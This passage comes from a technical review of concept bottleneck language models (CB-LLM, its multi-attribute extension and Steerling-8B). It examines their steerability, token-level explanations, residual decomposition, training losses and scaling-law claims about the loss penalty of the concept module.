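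These results show at most that CB-LLM usually writes readable text in the style of its training data. They don't show that it is as fluent as a model without the concept layer, and they include no held-out loss to measure how much the layer worsens prediction.

### Control over the text

To measure steerability, Sun and colleagues set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0. They then generated 100-token samples from an empty context and used a separate RoBERTa classifier to check whether each sample belonged to the intended class.

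Adversarial training raised steerability from 0.52 to 0.85 on AG News and from 0.21 to 0.76 on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues describe the scores without it as close to random generation, which is fair for SST2 but not for DBpedia, where 0.21 is three times the chance level.

The most informative result came from removing adversarial training, which hardly changed concept accuracy. The concept neurons still recognised the right label in 94% to 99% of texts, but switching them on often failed to change what the model wrote. The model evidently also represented the topic in the unsupervised layer and used that representation to generate text. A concept neuron can thus detect its concept accurately while having little influence on the output, just as a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. Adding adversarial training gave the neurons more influence than the concept loss alone did.

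Steering shows what a concept neuron can do when someone sets it to an extreme value, but not how much the neuron contributes when the model writes normally. The value of 100 may be far outside the normal range, which Sun and colleagues do not report. The concept loss applies softmax to the activations, so with four topics and the other three at zero, an activation of 10 already gives the correct topic a probability of 99.99%, and raising it further barely reduces this loss. The weight penalty might still push activations up, since smaller weights need larger activations to have the same effect.

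They also don't specify whether they steered the model when they measured perplexity. If they didn't, the table doesn't measure the fluency of steered text. Steering could make the text less fluent because a steered neuron adds the same amount to a token's logit at every position. A strong "sports" neuron raises the logit of "goal" as much where the sentence needs a verb as where it needs a noun, and the unsupervised neurons have to counteract this to keep the sentence grammatical.

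Bing and Shao reran the released model and reproduced its Yelp steerability score of 0.950 exactly, but they also found that the score can be misleading. The same RoBERTa classifier gave 0.916 to text from their failed steering method, which had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for text from a working method. A different sentiment classifier gave the failed method's text 0.500, which is chance. Bing and Shao attribute the high score to the RoBERTa classifier's tendency to label broken text as positive. This can't fully explain it, because the classifier also labeled 83% of the samples meant to be negative as negative. Perhaps the broken text still contained enough words with the intended sentiment. The 0.950 score therefore shows that one classifier usually found the intended sentiment in CB-LLM's samples, but a fluency test on the same samples would be needed to show that they were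 also good reviews.

### What the token explanations contain

In their ICLR talk, Sun and colleagues list "explainable token prediction" among the generator's benefits. As evidence, they show the ten tokens with the largest weights for each concept, and these tokens fit the concept's name. But they first removed tokens they considered non-meaningful, which could hide some that do not fit.

The activations also follow the text. In one review, the sentiment is neutral at the word "zero" and becomes strongly positive at "zero complaints". In another, it turns strongly negative at "terrible". So the explanation can change from one token to the next even with only two concepts.

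They don't report how much of a token's logit comes from the named concepts and how much from the unsupervised neurons, so readers can't tell whether "sports" accounts for most of the preference for "striker" or a tiny part of it. For their classifiers, they asked crowd workers to rate how well each neuron's name fit the texts that activated it most, and the average rating was 4.12 out of 5. They ran no comparable study of the generator's token explanations.

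### The four-neuron chatbot

The generators trained on reviews, news and encyclopedia entries imitate one kind of text instead of answering questions. To test something closer to a real assistant, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on two collections of conversations, ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat, with four named neurons. Two detect whether the user's query is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. An operator can read the first pair while the query comes in and set the second pair before the model answers.

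The chatbot classified queries in the test set with an accuracy of 0.9996. Its replies followed the chosen setting with a steerability of 0.9137, so about one reply in twelve did not match the setting. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can set the neurons can also ask for toxic replies.

The detection figure may overstate how well the neurons identify harm. If most harmful queries came from one collection and most benign queries from the other, a neuron could score well by responding to the collection's style. Testing the chatbot on queries from a third source could rule this out, but Sun and colleagues do not report such a test.

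They also report no perplexity for the chatbot, no comparison of its replies with those of an ordinary Llama3-8B, and no measure of whether it answers questions correctly or follows instructions. A chatbot that replied to every query with the same polite sentence could get a high score for benign replies. The explanations are also very coarse. If a user asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the named neurons could indicate that the question and the answer were harmless, but they would not explain why the model wrote "Darwin" rather than "Wallace".

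### Rival claims and later extensions

Sun and colleagues call their model the first interpretable autoregressive language model or chatbot. It is plausibly the first concept bottleneck chatbot, but whether the broader claim holds depends on what counts as interpretable, because Backpack language models already made predictions from interpretable vectors for each token in 2023. At the same conference, Ismail and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, claimed the first concept bottleneck model for generative language modelling. Their models, with up to 3 billion parameters, fill in missing parts of protein sequences instead of writing from left to right. They also connect concepts to tokens linearly, and the conference abstract reports perplexity comparable to that of ordinary protein models. This is closer to the comparison that CB-LLM lacks, although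 proteins have a vocabulary of about 20 amino acids and predicting them is a very different task from writing English.

Bing and Shao extended the approach to several concepts at once, which CB-LLM had not attempted. Their generator writes restaurant reviews with a chosen sentiment, cuisine, tense and writing style associated with men or women. It represents each attribute with 32 numbers instead of a single neuron, and someone has to choose those numbers before the model can write. The obvious method is to search for numbers that the model's own classifiers assign to the desired attributes. This produced the broken text, because the search ended three to seven times farther from the values seen in training than a working choice did. Using estimated average values for each combination of attributes worked much better. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on a combination that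 had not occurred in training reached 76.1%, against a chance level of 42.5%.

Bing and Shao's generator compared less favourably with other methods. On the same GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, it reached 61.5%, while the best method without a concept bottleneck reached 68.7%. Unlike CB-LLM, their design uses the concept values to adjust the hidden states at every layer instead of adding them to the logits at the end, so nobody can read off how much "negative" contributed to a particular word.

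*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines named concept neurons with features that a sparse autoencoder learns by itself. In experiments on models that describe or generate images, the combination improved steerability by about 2% on average over the sparse autoencoder alone. This addresses CB-LLM's shortage of concepts, but only for models that work with images.

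Madsen and colleagues address the same shortage in text with their much larger concept library.

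## How can a model be pretrained so that each token's score splits into concepts?

Sun and colleagues needed only a few concepts for their generators and could take them from the datasets' existing labels. But pretraining needs about a trillion tokens of text, and nobody had labelled that much with concepts. Madsen and colleagues therefore produced the labels first, then trained Steerling-8B from scratch with a concept layer. They argue that pretraining can shape what a network learns from the start, whereas fine-tuning has to rearrange what it has already learned.

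### Labels for a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues built their labelling system, Atlas, because existing concept lists did not suit them. One list consisted of 40,000 frequent words, but a single word can't name a topic that takes several sentences to express. Features from sparse autoencoders might mean nothing to a person, and lists such as CB-LLM's were too narrow.

Atlas started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. A program split them at sentence boundaries into 44 million chunks. Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For a passage about how a Pokémon game generates rare creatures, the tags included "video-games", "how-to", "neutral" and "streaks". Madsen and colleagues chose this model mainly because it kept to the required format, since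 even 1% of answers breaking the format would have lost them nearly half a million chunks.

This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Many meant nearly the same thing, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". To merge them, Madsen and colleagues converted each tag into a vector that represents its meaning and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters. Mistral-Small rated how well sampled tags from each cluster belonged together, and about 17,000 clusters failed. The model then wrote a name and one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Adding short lists for tone, demographic references and alignment brought the total to 33,732.

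The tags described a chunk's subject, purpose and style, so the library has many concepts for topics (38% of its concepts belong to science) but is unlikely to contain the grammatical concepts that would help explain words like "the".

To label the full training corpus, Madsen and colleagues trained a much smaller annotator on 2.3 million of the chunks, then ran it on about 11 billion chunks (1.5 trillion tokens).

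Each stage made the labels somewhat less accurate. A language model rated their relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new chunks 2.94. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the language model did. Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's predictions.

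### Filling in blocks of text

Steerling-8B does not write from left to right one token at a time. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring text that a program has partly hidden. During training, the program replaces randomly chosen tokens with a mask symbol, and the model predicts the originals. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of masked positions and $\tilde{x}$ the partly masked text, the language-modelling loss is

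$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \ln p(x^i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

An autoregressive model has to predict "striker" from "The" and whatever came before it. A diffusion model might be given "The [blank] scored a late [blank] against Leeds" and predict each missing word from the words on both sides of it.

Steerling-8B works in blocks of 64 tokens. Each position can use information only from its own block, including later positions in it, and from earlier blocks. To generate text in the benchmark tests, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and predicts all of them. The program keeps only the prediction in which the model is most confident, and the model then predicts the rest again. After 64 rounds the block is complete and the next one begins. The model might therefore settle on "Leeds" before "striker", and the explanation of "striker" would then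 depend partly on a word that comes after it in the text.

*Causal Diffusion Language Models* (Ismail and Adebayo, 2025) introduced this design with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It reported that the model wrote coherent text and matched standard diffusion models on benchmarks. In a standard diffusion model, every token can influence every other, so the model must recompute the whole text each round. With causal blocks, the model can store its computations for finished blocks and reuse them, much as ordinary chatbots do.

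An earlier method, block diffusion, has the same advantage but needs both a masked and a clean copy of the text during training. Causal diffusion omits the clean copy, which roughly halves the training compute. The drawback is that earlier blocks are usually partly masked during training but always complete during generation. Madsen and colleagues mask each block at its own random rate, so the model sometimes trains on nearly complete blocks, but long, fully unmasked contexts must be rare.

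They preferred diffusion for two main reasons. First, training teaches the model to treat the mask symbol as missing information, so replacing a word in a prompt with a mask is a sound way to test how much that word mattered. Ordinary autoregressive training provides no such symbol. Second, diffusion suits concepts that take several words to express, because the model can vary where in a block it expresses them.

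Neither reason has to do with splitting a token's score into concepts, which requires only a hidden state and a linear output head. Autoregressive models have both, and Madsen and colleagues fitted the same concept module to some of them in their smaller scaling experiments. Those models provide more direct evidence about ordinary chatbots than Steerling-8B does, especially on perplexity. Researchers can usually only estimate an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss, so its perplexity isn't comparable with an autoregressive model's.

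### The concept module

The concept module sits between the transformer and the output head. It takes the hidden state $h$ at one position and computes an activation for each of the $n = 33{,}732$ known concepts and $m = 101{,}196$ unknown ones:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h)).$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are small networks, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each concept has its own activation, so the activations for "football" and "match reports" can both be close to 1.

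Each concept also has an embedding, a learned vector of the same length as the hidden state. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results:

$$\hat{k} = k_1 K_1 + k_2 K_2 + \dots + k_n K_n, \qquad \hat{u} = u_1 U_1 + u_2 U_2 + \dots + u_m U_m.$$

$K_i$ is the embedding of known concept $i$, and $U_j$ that of unknown concept $j$. Whatever these two sums fail to reproduce is the residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. The output head receives all three parts:

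$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Because the output head is linear, the logit of a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \underbrace{\sum_{i} k_i\, K_i^\top W_y}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j} u_j\, U_j^\top W_y}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon^\top W_y}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Each named concept $i$ contributes $k_i K_i^\top W_y$ to the logit of token $y$. The factor $K_i^\top W_y$ corresponds to the weight between concept and token in the hospital example. It equals the logit $y$ would have if the hidden state were only that concept's embedding.

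CB-LLM instead learned a separate weight for every pair of concept and token, which would take about 3.4 billion weights with Steerling-8B's library and vocabulary. Steerling-8B's embeddings for known concepts take only about 138 million numbers, and the whole module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters.

The unknown concepts have no names during training. Guide Labs examined them afterwards and presented a sample of 50 in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. Full embeddings for all the unknown concepts would need more than 400 million numbers, so Madsen and colleagues build each embedding as a mixture of the same 256 learned vectors, which takes about 27 million. As a result, $\hat{u}$ can vary in at most 256 independent directions, while the hidden state has 4,096. The named concepts or the residual must supply any part of the hidden state that lies outside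 those 256 directions.

### Splitting one logit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden state has two entries, $h = (2.0, 1.4)$, and the output head's row for "hospital" is $(1.5, 1.0)$. The logit of "hospital" is then $2.0 \times 1.5 + 1.4 \times 1.0 = 4.4$. The module has two known concepts, "illness" and "travel", and one unknown concept.

| Part | Activation | Embedding | Activation × embedding | Contribution to "hospital" |
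|---|---|---|---|---|
| illness | 0.8 | (2.0, 0.5) | (1.6, 0.4) | +2.80 |
| travel | 0.4 | (−1.0, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.40 |
| unknown concept | 0.6 | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.3, 0.6) | +1.05 |
| residual | – | – | (0.5, 0.2) | +0.95 |
| **Sum** | | | **(2.0, 1.4)** | **4.40** |

The residual's vector is the hidden state minus the three vectors above it. The named concepts contribute 2.40 of the 4.40, and the unlabelled channel (the unknown concept and the residual) contributes the other 2.00.

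The formula applies to every token, but Madsen and colleagues report contributions for whole chunks, adding up a concept's contributions to all the tokens the model wrote in each chunk. This matches how the labels work, but it can hide opposing effects. If "travel" raised the logit of one word by 2 and lowered that of another by 2, its total would be zero.

### Adding the parts returns the original hidden state

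The vectors in the table add up to $h$, and they would do so for any choice of activations. Substituting the definition of the residual into the formula for $\bar{h}$ gives

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h.$$

The output head therefore receives the same vector as it would without the concept module, and every logit is the ordinary $h^\top W_y$. If the module detected illness badly and gave it an activation of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the concept's contribution would fall from 2.80 to 0.35, and the residual's would rise from 0.95 to 3.40. The logit of "hospital" would still be 4.40, and the model would choose its words exactly as before, but the explanation would be much worse.

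Madsen and colleagues write that their architecture "forces every prediction to pass through an additive concept representation". When the residual is included, this is true only in the weak sense that any vector can be written as the sum of some chosen vectors and a remainder, so the module doesn't limit what reaches the output head.

Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the documentation of the released software, describes the same computation, which adds the known part, the unknown part and epsilon, then applies the output head. Elsewhere it says that the sum only approximately equals the hidden state, perhaps because of rounding, since the paper's definition makes them exactly equal. It also calls epsilon a "small correction term", but nothing in the definition keeps it small. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the post that announced the model, more accurately describes the residual as capturing "whatever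 remains".

The identity also means that switching off "illness" has no effect if the program then recomputes the residual, because the residual grows by exactly the vector that the edit removed. The edit lowers the logit by 2.80, as the explanation predicts, only if the program keeps the residual at its old value.

A module without a residual would be a bottleneck. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* described a version that rebuilt the hidden state from known and unknown concepts alone. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual in Steerling-8B because, in their tests, the model lost too much capability without it.

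Because of this identity, the concept module removes nothing from the hidden state when Steerling-8B generates text. Any loss of fluency must therefore come from training, when the model also had to learn concepts. How much the named concepts matter depends entirely on training too.

### Training the concepts

The total loss has four terms, with weights $\lambda$ that set the importance of the last three:

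$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}.$$

The first is the language-modelling loss. For the autoregressive models, it is the usual next-token loss.

**The concept loss** trains the known activations to match the Atlas labels. The labels apply to chunks and the activations to tokens, so Madsen and colleagues first combine the activations. If $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$, the combined probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk is

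$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t}).$$

They call this OR-aggregation, because the result is high if the concept is active at the first token, or the second, or any other. In the diffusion models, the product covers only the masked tokens. The loss compares the result with the label $y_c$, which is 1 if Atlas assigned the concept to the chunk and 0 if it did not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\left[y_c \ln k_c^{\text{chunk}} + (1-y_c)\ln(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}})\right].$$

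Suppose a chunk about football has 100 masked tokens. If "football" has an activation of 0.87 at "striker" and 0 everywhere else, the combined probability is 0.87. An activation of 0.02 at all 100 tokens also gives about 0.87. The concept loss from the labels is therefore the same in both cases, although the language-modelling loss may favour one of them. Only the first set of activations would help to explain why the model wrote "striker".

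The concept loss also treats a missing label as evidence that the concept is absent. Madsen and colleagues avoided this assumption when they trained the annotator, because Mistral-Small had listed only some of the concepts in each chunk. In their test on new chunks, the annotator assigned each chunk about eight of the 33,732 labels, and it will have missed some that applied. If it misses "football" in a chunk, the loss penalises Steerling-8B for correctly detecting football there.

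**The reconstruction loss** trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the named concepts leave out. Let $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ be the sum of the embeddings of the concepts that Atlas assigned to the chunk. The target for the unknown part is $h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}$, and the loss is the average squared distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{M}} \left\|\hat{u}_t - (h_t - \hat{k}^{\text{true}})\right\|^2.$$

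Since the labels apply to the whole chunk, $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ is the same at "striker", "the" and "87". The target for the unknown concepts therefore includes all the differences between the hidden states at these positions. The loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what distinguishes one word from the next, even where a named concept could represent some of it.

Madsen and colleagues state that the residual is zero when the unknown part reaches its target. This holds only if the known part is also right. Substituting the target for $\hat{u}$ in the definition of the residual gives

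$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - (h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}) = \hat{k}^{\text{true}} - \hat{k}.$$

The residual would then contain the difference between the labels and the model's own concept activations. The explanation would be better if the model activated "football" only at the words that express it, but the residual would have to supply the missing "football" everywhere else.

**The independence loss** discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. It measures how strongly the numbers in $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ rise and fall together across the masked tokens:

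$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)}\left\|\Psi^\top \Phi\right\|_F^2.$$

$\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are tables of the known and unknown parts, with one row per masked token and the average of each column subtracted. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The loss is zero when no column of $\Phi$ is correlated with any column of $\Psi$.

This loss has the same purpose as CB-LLM's adversarial classifier. It also has a similar weakness, because two parts can be uncorrelated and still carry information about the same topic.

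During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the part of the module that computes the unknown concepts. Of the three added losses, only the concept loss also trains the transformer.

### True labels and residual dropout

Early in training, the concept activations are close to random, so Madsen and colleagues often replace the known part with $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ before passing it to the output head, a technique called teacher forcing. This also helps to prevent concept leakage. When the output head receives the true labels, the language-modelling loss doesn't push the model to encode grammatical information in the activation of "football". Koh and colleagues had used true labels throughout training for one version of their image models.

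The unknown concepts have no true labels, so Madsen and colleagues replace $\hat{u}$ with its target, $h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}$. At the start of pretraining they always make both replacements, and the two parts then add up to the full hidden state:

$$\hat{k}^{\text{true}} + (h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}) = h.$$

Even with perfect labels, the output head receives everything the transformer computed. The replacements become less frequent as training proceeds, down to a probability of 0.5 for each part. In tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, lowering this probability further made the concepts' embeddings match their names less well and did not improve capability.

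Replacing only the known part, while keeping the residual computed from the model's own activations, gives the output head $h + (\hat{k}^{\text{true}} - \hat{k})$, the hidden state plus a correction for the errors in the concept activations. This correction can reveal information about the masked words, because the annotator saw them when labelling the chunk. For example, a "football" label makes it easier to guess that a masked word is "striker". No such label exists when a chatbot writes a new answer.

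The other technique is dropout, which sets a random part of the residual to zero during training. In the hospital example, removing the entire residual would lower the logit of "hospital" from 4.40 to 3.45. If "illness" had an activation of only 0.1, removing the residual would lower the logit to 1.00. Dropout therefore makes word prediction depend on the quality of the decomposition, because a model that puts less into the residual predicts better when part of it is removed. However, the unknown concepts can compensate for the missing residual as well as the named ones can, so dropout encourages the model to use the module but not to use concepts that a person can read.

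### From pretraining to a chatbot

Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. Madsen and colleagues then continued with 150 billion tokens of mid-training, which contained more mathematics and code. They also used this stage to make the model depend more on its own concepts:

- The true labels disappeared gradually. Their probability fell from 0.5 to 0, and the unknown part was the model's own from the start of mid-training.
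- The dropout rate for the residual rose from 0.1 to 0.3.
- Only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones could contribute at each token.
- The independence loss gained a second term that discourages correlation between the residual and the known concepts.

Four short phases also trained the model to respond when someone steers it by adding a concept to its hidden state.

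The limit on active concepts reduces a token's explanation from nearly 135,000 concept contributions to at most 160, plus the residual. This makes the explanation far easier to read, but it doesn't reduce the information that reaches the output head. If the module leaves out the 33rd known concept, for example, that concept's contribution becomes part of the residual. Selecting concepts by activation can also leave out some that matter to the explanation, because a concept with a low activation might have a large effect on a particular token if its embedding aligns strongly with that token's row in the output head.

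Ending teacher forcing makes training more like actual use, where the model has no labels, but it also removes one of the protections against leakage. Whenever dropout removes part of the residual, the language-modelling loss can again reward a named concept for carrying information not covered by its name. The concept loss has to counteract this with labels that apply only to whole chunks.

To turn the model into a chatbot, Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned it on conversations that the Atlas annotator had labelled in the same way. They kept the language-modelling, concept, reconstruction and independence losses, but applied them only to the assistant's last reply in each conversation. The program still masked words in the user's messages so that masking a word in a prompt would remain a valid test of its importance. They left out the usual final stage of training, which adjusts a chatbot's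 answers to people's preferences.

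## Does building in concepts raise the loss, and does the penalty grow with scale?

With its residual in place, the concept module passes the hidden state on unchanged, so it can harm a model's predictions only by changing what the model learns. Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the module and compared their losses on held-out text. They conclude that the module adds "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" to the loss (the backbone is the network without the module) and that this offset does not grow with scale.

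### Four families of models

The study covers autoregressive transformers, causal diffusion models like Steerling-8B, and a version of each with the concept module. All were trained on the same web text with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The two autoregressive families are the most relevant to ordinary chatbots.

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. To compare the families fairly, Madsen and colleagues set four compute budgets for each, counted in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations). At each budget they trained four to six model sizes, choosing the number of tokens so that total compute stayed within 15% of the budget. They then fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best loss the family can reach at that budget.

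| | Compute budgets (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Plain models | 6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ |
| Models with the concept module | 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 1.1 × 10²⁰, 3.09 × 10²⁰ |

The concept models have higher budgets because the concept module is larger than the backbone in the smallest of them, which makes the estimates at the lowest budget unreliable. Madsen and colleagues say the study spans three orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest budget in the table is about 50 times the smallest. The budgets of the plain and concept models overlap over a factor of about ten. Model sizes vary more, with backbones of 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters.

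### How large is the gap?

For each family, Madsen and colleagues fitted a power law to the best losses:

$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}$$

Here $C$ is the compute budget and $a$ a constant. The exponent $\alpha_L$ is −0.060 for the plain autoregressive models and −0.070 for those with concepts, so the loss falls slightly faster with compute when the models include the concept module. We can't tell from the exponents alone which family has the lower loss, because that also depends on $a$, which Madsen and colleagues do not report. They also give no table of the losses, so readers can't look up the gap between the two families at equal compute, which would be the most useful number in the comparison.

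Charts in the June version of the study by Madsen and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They plot the loss of the plain autoregressive models on a scale marked from 2.6 to 3.4 nats and that of the concept models on one marked from 2.8 to 3.6. If the best model in each chart lies near the lowest mark, the plain models reached about 2.6 nats with 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the concept models reached about 2.8 with three times that compute. Extrapolating the concept models' power law back to 10²⁰ FLOPs gives about 3.0 nats.

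A somewhat better estimate is possible for diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues report that, for diffusion models with concepts, a power law with an exponent of −0.072 predicts a loss of 2.25 at 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs. Working backwards gives a loss of about 3.6 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The lowest mark on the chart for plain diffusion models is 3.4.

| Estimated values at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
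|---|---|---|
| Loss of the best plain model | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Loss of the best concept model | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Gap in nats (plausible range) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.7) | 0.2 (0.2 to 0.4) |
| Perplexity ratio (plausible range) | 1.5 (1.2 to 2.0) | 1.3 (1.2 to 1.5) |

The ranges are estimates read from the charts' scales. They are wide because the marks are 0.2 nats apart and the best models could lie slightly above or well below the lowest mark. Publishing the losses would settle the matter, but a gap close to zero is already hard to reconcile with the charts. The concept models apparently predict text worse than plain models trained with the same compute, and their perplexity is probably at least a fifth higher.

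### What a loss gap costs in compute

Whether a gap of a few tenths of a nat is small depends on how hard it would be to close. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, even minor differences are expensive. If a concept model's loss is $r$ times that of a plain model, and more compute would lower it at the plain family's rate, the compute must increase by a factor of

$$r^{1/0.060} \approx r^{16.7}.$$

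Making up for a 1% higher loss therefore takes about 18% more compute, and making up for a 5% higher loss takes about 2.25 times the original compute. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so an extra 18% would be about 29,000 GPU-hours.

For the estimated autoregressive losses, 3.0 against 2.6, the compute factor is more than ten. At the favourable end of the range, it is more than three. The factor of ten doesn't require extending the curve beyond the tested budgets, because the plain family's power law gives a loss of about 3.1 at its lowest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If the estimates are right, the best concept model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs predicts text only slightly better than a plain model trained with a sixteenth of the compute.

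The conversion also shows why a "fixed offset" can be misleading. Suppose the gap were exactly 0.1 nats at every scale. The percentage gap in perplexity would then be constant too, but closing it would become more expensive as the models improved:

| Plain model's loss | Concept model's loss | Compute needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 times |
| 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 times |
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 times |

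The compute needed would probably rise faster than this, because a pure power law implies that loss can fall to zero. Text contains some uncertainty that no model can remove, and as loss approaches that limit, each further reduction takes more compute than the power law predicts.

### Is the penalty fixed?

In the fits by Madsen and colleagues, the plain and concept models have different slopes. For the autoregressive models, the 90% interval for the exponent runs from −0.062 to −0.058 without concepts and from −0.072 to −0.067 with them, so the slopes differ by more than the estimated error. For the diffusion models the difference is larger, with exponents of −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. Yet when Madsen and colleagues announced the results in June, they wrote that the interpretable models follow the plain ones with "the same slope and a small constant gap". In an early post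 on scaling the concept module, Guide Labs had also called interpretability a "fixed tax" that preserves scaling laws.

The August version refers instead to a fixed offset in the exponents. But an exponent sets how quickly loss falls, so the gap between two families with different exponents must change with scale. Here it changes in the concept models' favour. For the autoregressive families, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the ratio of the two losses by about 2.3%. Within the tested range, the evidence suggests that the penalty shrinks with scale.

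This trend can't continue indefinitely. Steerling-8B had a loss of 2.72, far above the 2.25 predicted by extending its family's curve as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If both diffusion curves continued as straight lines, the estimates above imply that the concept models would overtake the plain ones at a budget smaller than Steerling-8B's and pull further ahead with more compute.

Madsen and colleagues also examine how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. The best number of parameters grows as another power of compute, with an exponent of 0.528 for the plain autoregressive models and 0.621 for those with concepts. They call this shift small, but if compute rose a thousandfold, the best size would grow 38-fold for the plain models and 73-fold for those with concepts. For diffusion models, the direction of the shift is unclear, because the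 exponent is 0.632 without concepts, while the paper gives the exponent with concepts as 0.686 in the text of an appendix and 0.503 in the table beside it.

### An implausibly low limit

To allow for the uncertainty in text itself, Madsen and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

$$L(P, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. As both increase, the last two terms approach zero and the loss approaches $L_\infty$, the irreducible loss. The fits give these values:

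| Family | Irreducible loss | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1.857 | 1.522 to 1.928 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 1.193 | 0.490 to 1.587 |
| Diffusion | 2.658 | 1.950 to 2.839 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 1.942 | 0.137 to 2.471 |

The perplexity limits implied by the first two rows are not believable. With unlimited parameters and data, a plain autoregressive model would reach 6.4 and a concept model would reach 3.3. Both families predict the same text split into the same tokens, so the uncertainty in that text is the same for both. The module also leaves the hidden state unchanged, so copying a concept model's backbone and output head into a plain model would give identical predictions. The lowest possible loss for a plain model therefore can't be higher than for a concept model of the same size.

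Training on concept labels could still help a model learn faster, because the labels contain some information from Mistral-Small about the text that a plain model has to learn without them. But this advantage should stop mattering with unlimited data, and the rough estimates at 10²⁰ FLOPs show no sign of it.

The more likely cause is that Madsen and colleagues kept the concept library the same size for every model, so a small backbone has to support as many concepts as a large one. The shares of training compute below are calculated from their formula for compute per token.

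| Parameters in the backbone | Module's share of all parameters | Module's share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 66% |
| 87 million | 55% | 34% |
| 401 million | 26% | 16% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% | 4% |

The smallest concept models thus have an extra handicap that fades with size, which makes the loss of concept models fall more steeply. The formula has no term for this handicap, so fitting it treats an unusually fast fall between small and medium models as ordinary scaling and sets the irreducible loss too low. Madsen and colleagues recognise this bias, saying that the true rate of improvement is probably slower than the fitted exponent and that the formula absorbs the curvature into the irreducible loss. This is a good reason not to read 1.193 as a property of language or of concept models.

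The intervals for the two autoregressive families overlap slightly, around 1.55, so the data do not rule out a shared limit. In the June version, Madsen and colleagues gave the concept family a narrower interval, 0.613 to 1.356, which did not overlap with the plain family's.

However, the compute spent on the module explains only part of the gap at equal budgets. The plain family's exponent implies that spending 16% of a 401-million-parameter model's compute on the module raises its loss by only about 1%, but the estimated gaps are several times larger. The rest presumably comes from training, where the concept loss competes with word prediction for the backbone's capacity and the random removal of parts of the residual disrupts word prediction. Madsen and colleagues didn't measure these effects separately.

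The module's falling share of compute also depends on keeping the library fixed. A larger chatbot might know about many more subjects, and users might want the library to name them. If developers expanded the library along with the model, the module's share would fall more slowly than in the table, or not at all.

### Could the true labels have lowered the loss?

A more serious explanation for the low floor is also possible. During training, the output head often receives the true concept labels instead of the model's own activations. If it had also received them when Madsen and colleagues measured the loss, the concept models would have had an unfair advantage.

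Atlas labels whole chunks, so a "football" label can reveal something about words that an autoregressive model has yet to predict. With such labels, the model's loss could fall below the minimum possible from the preceding words alone, which would make the comparison with a plain model meaningless.

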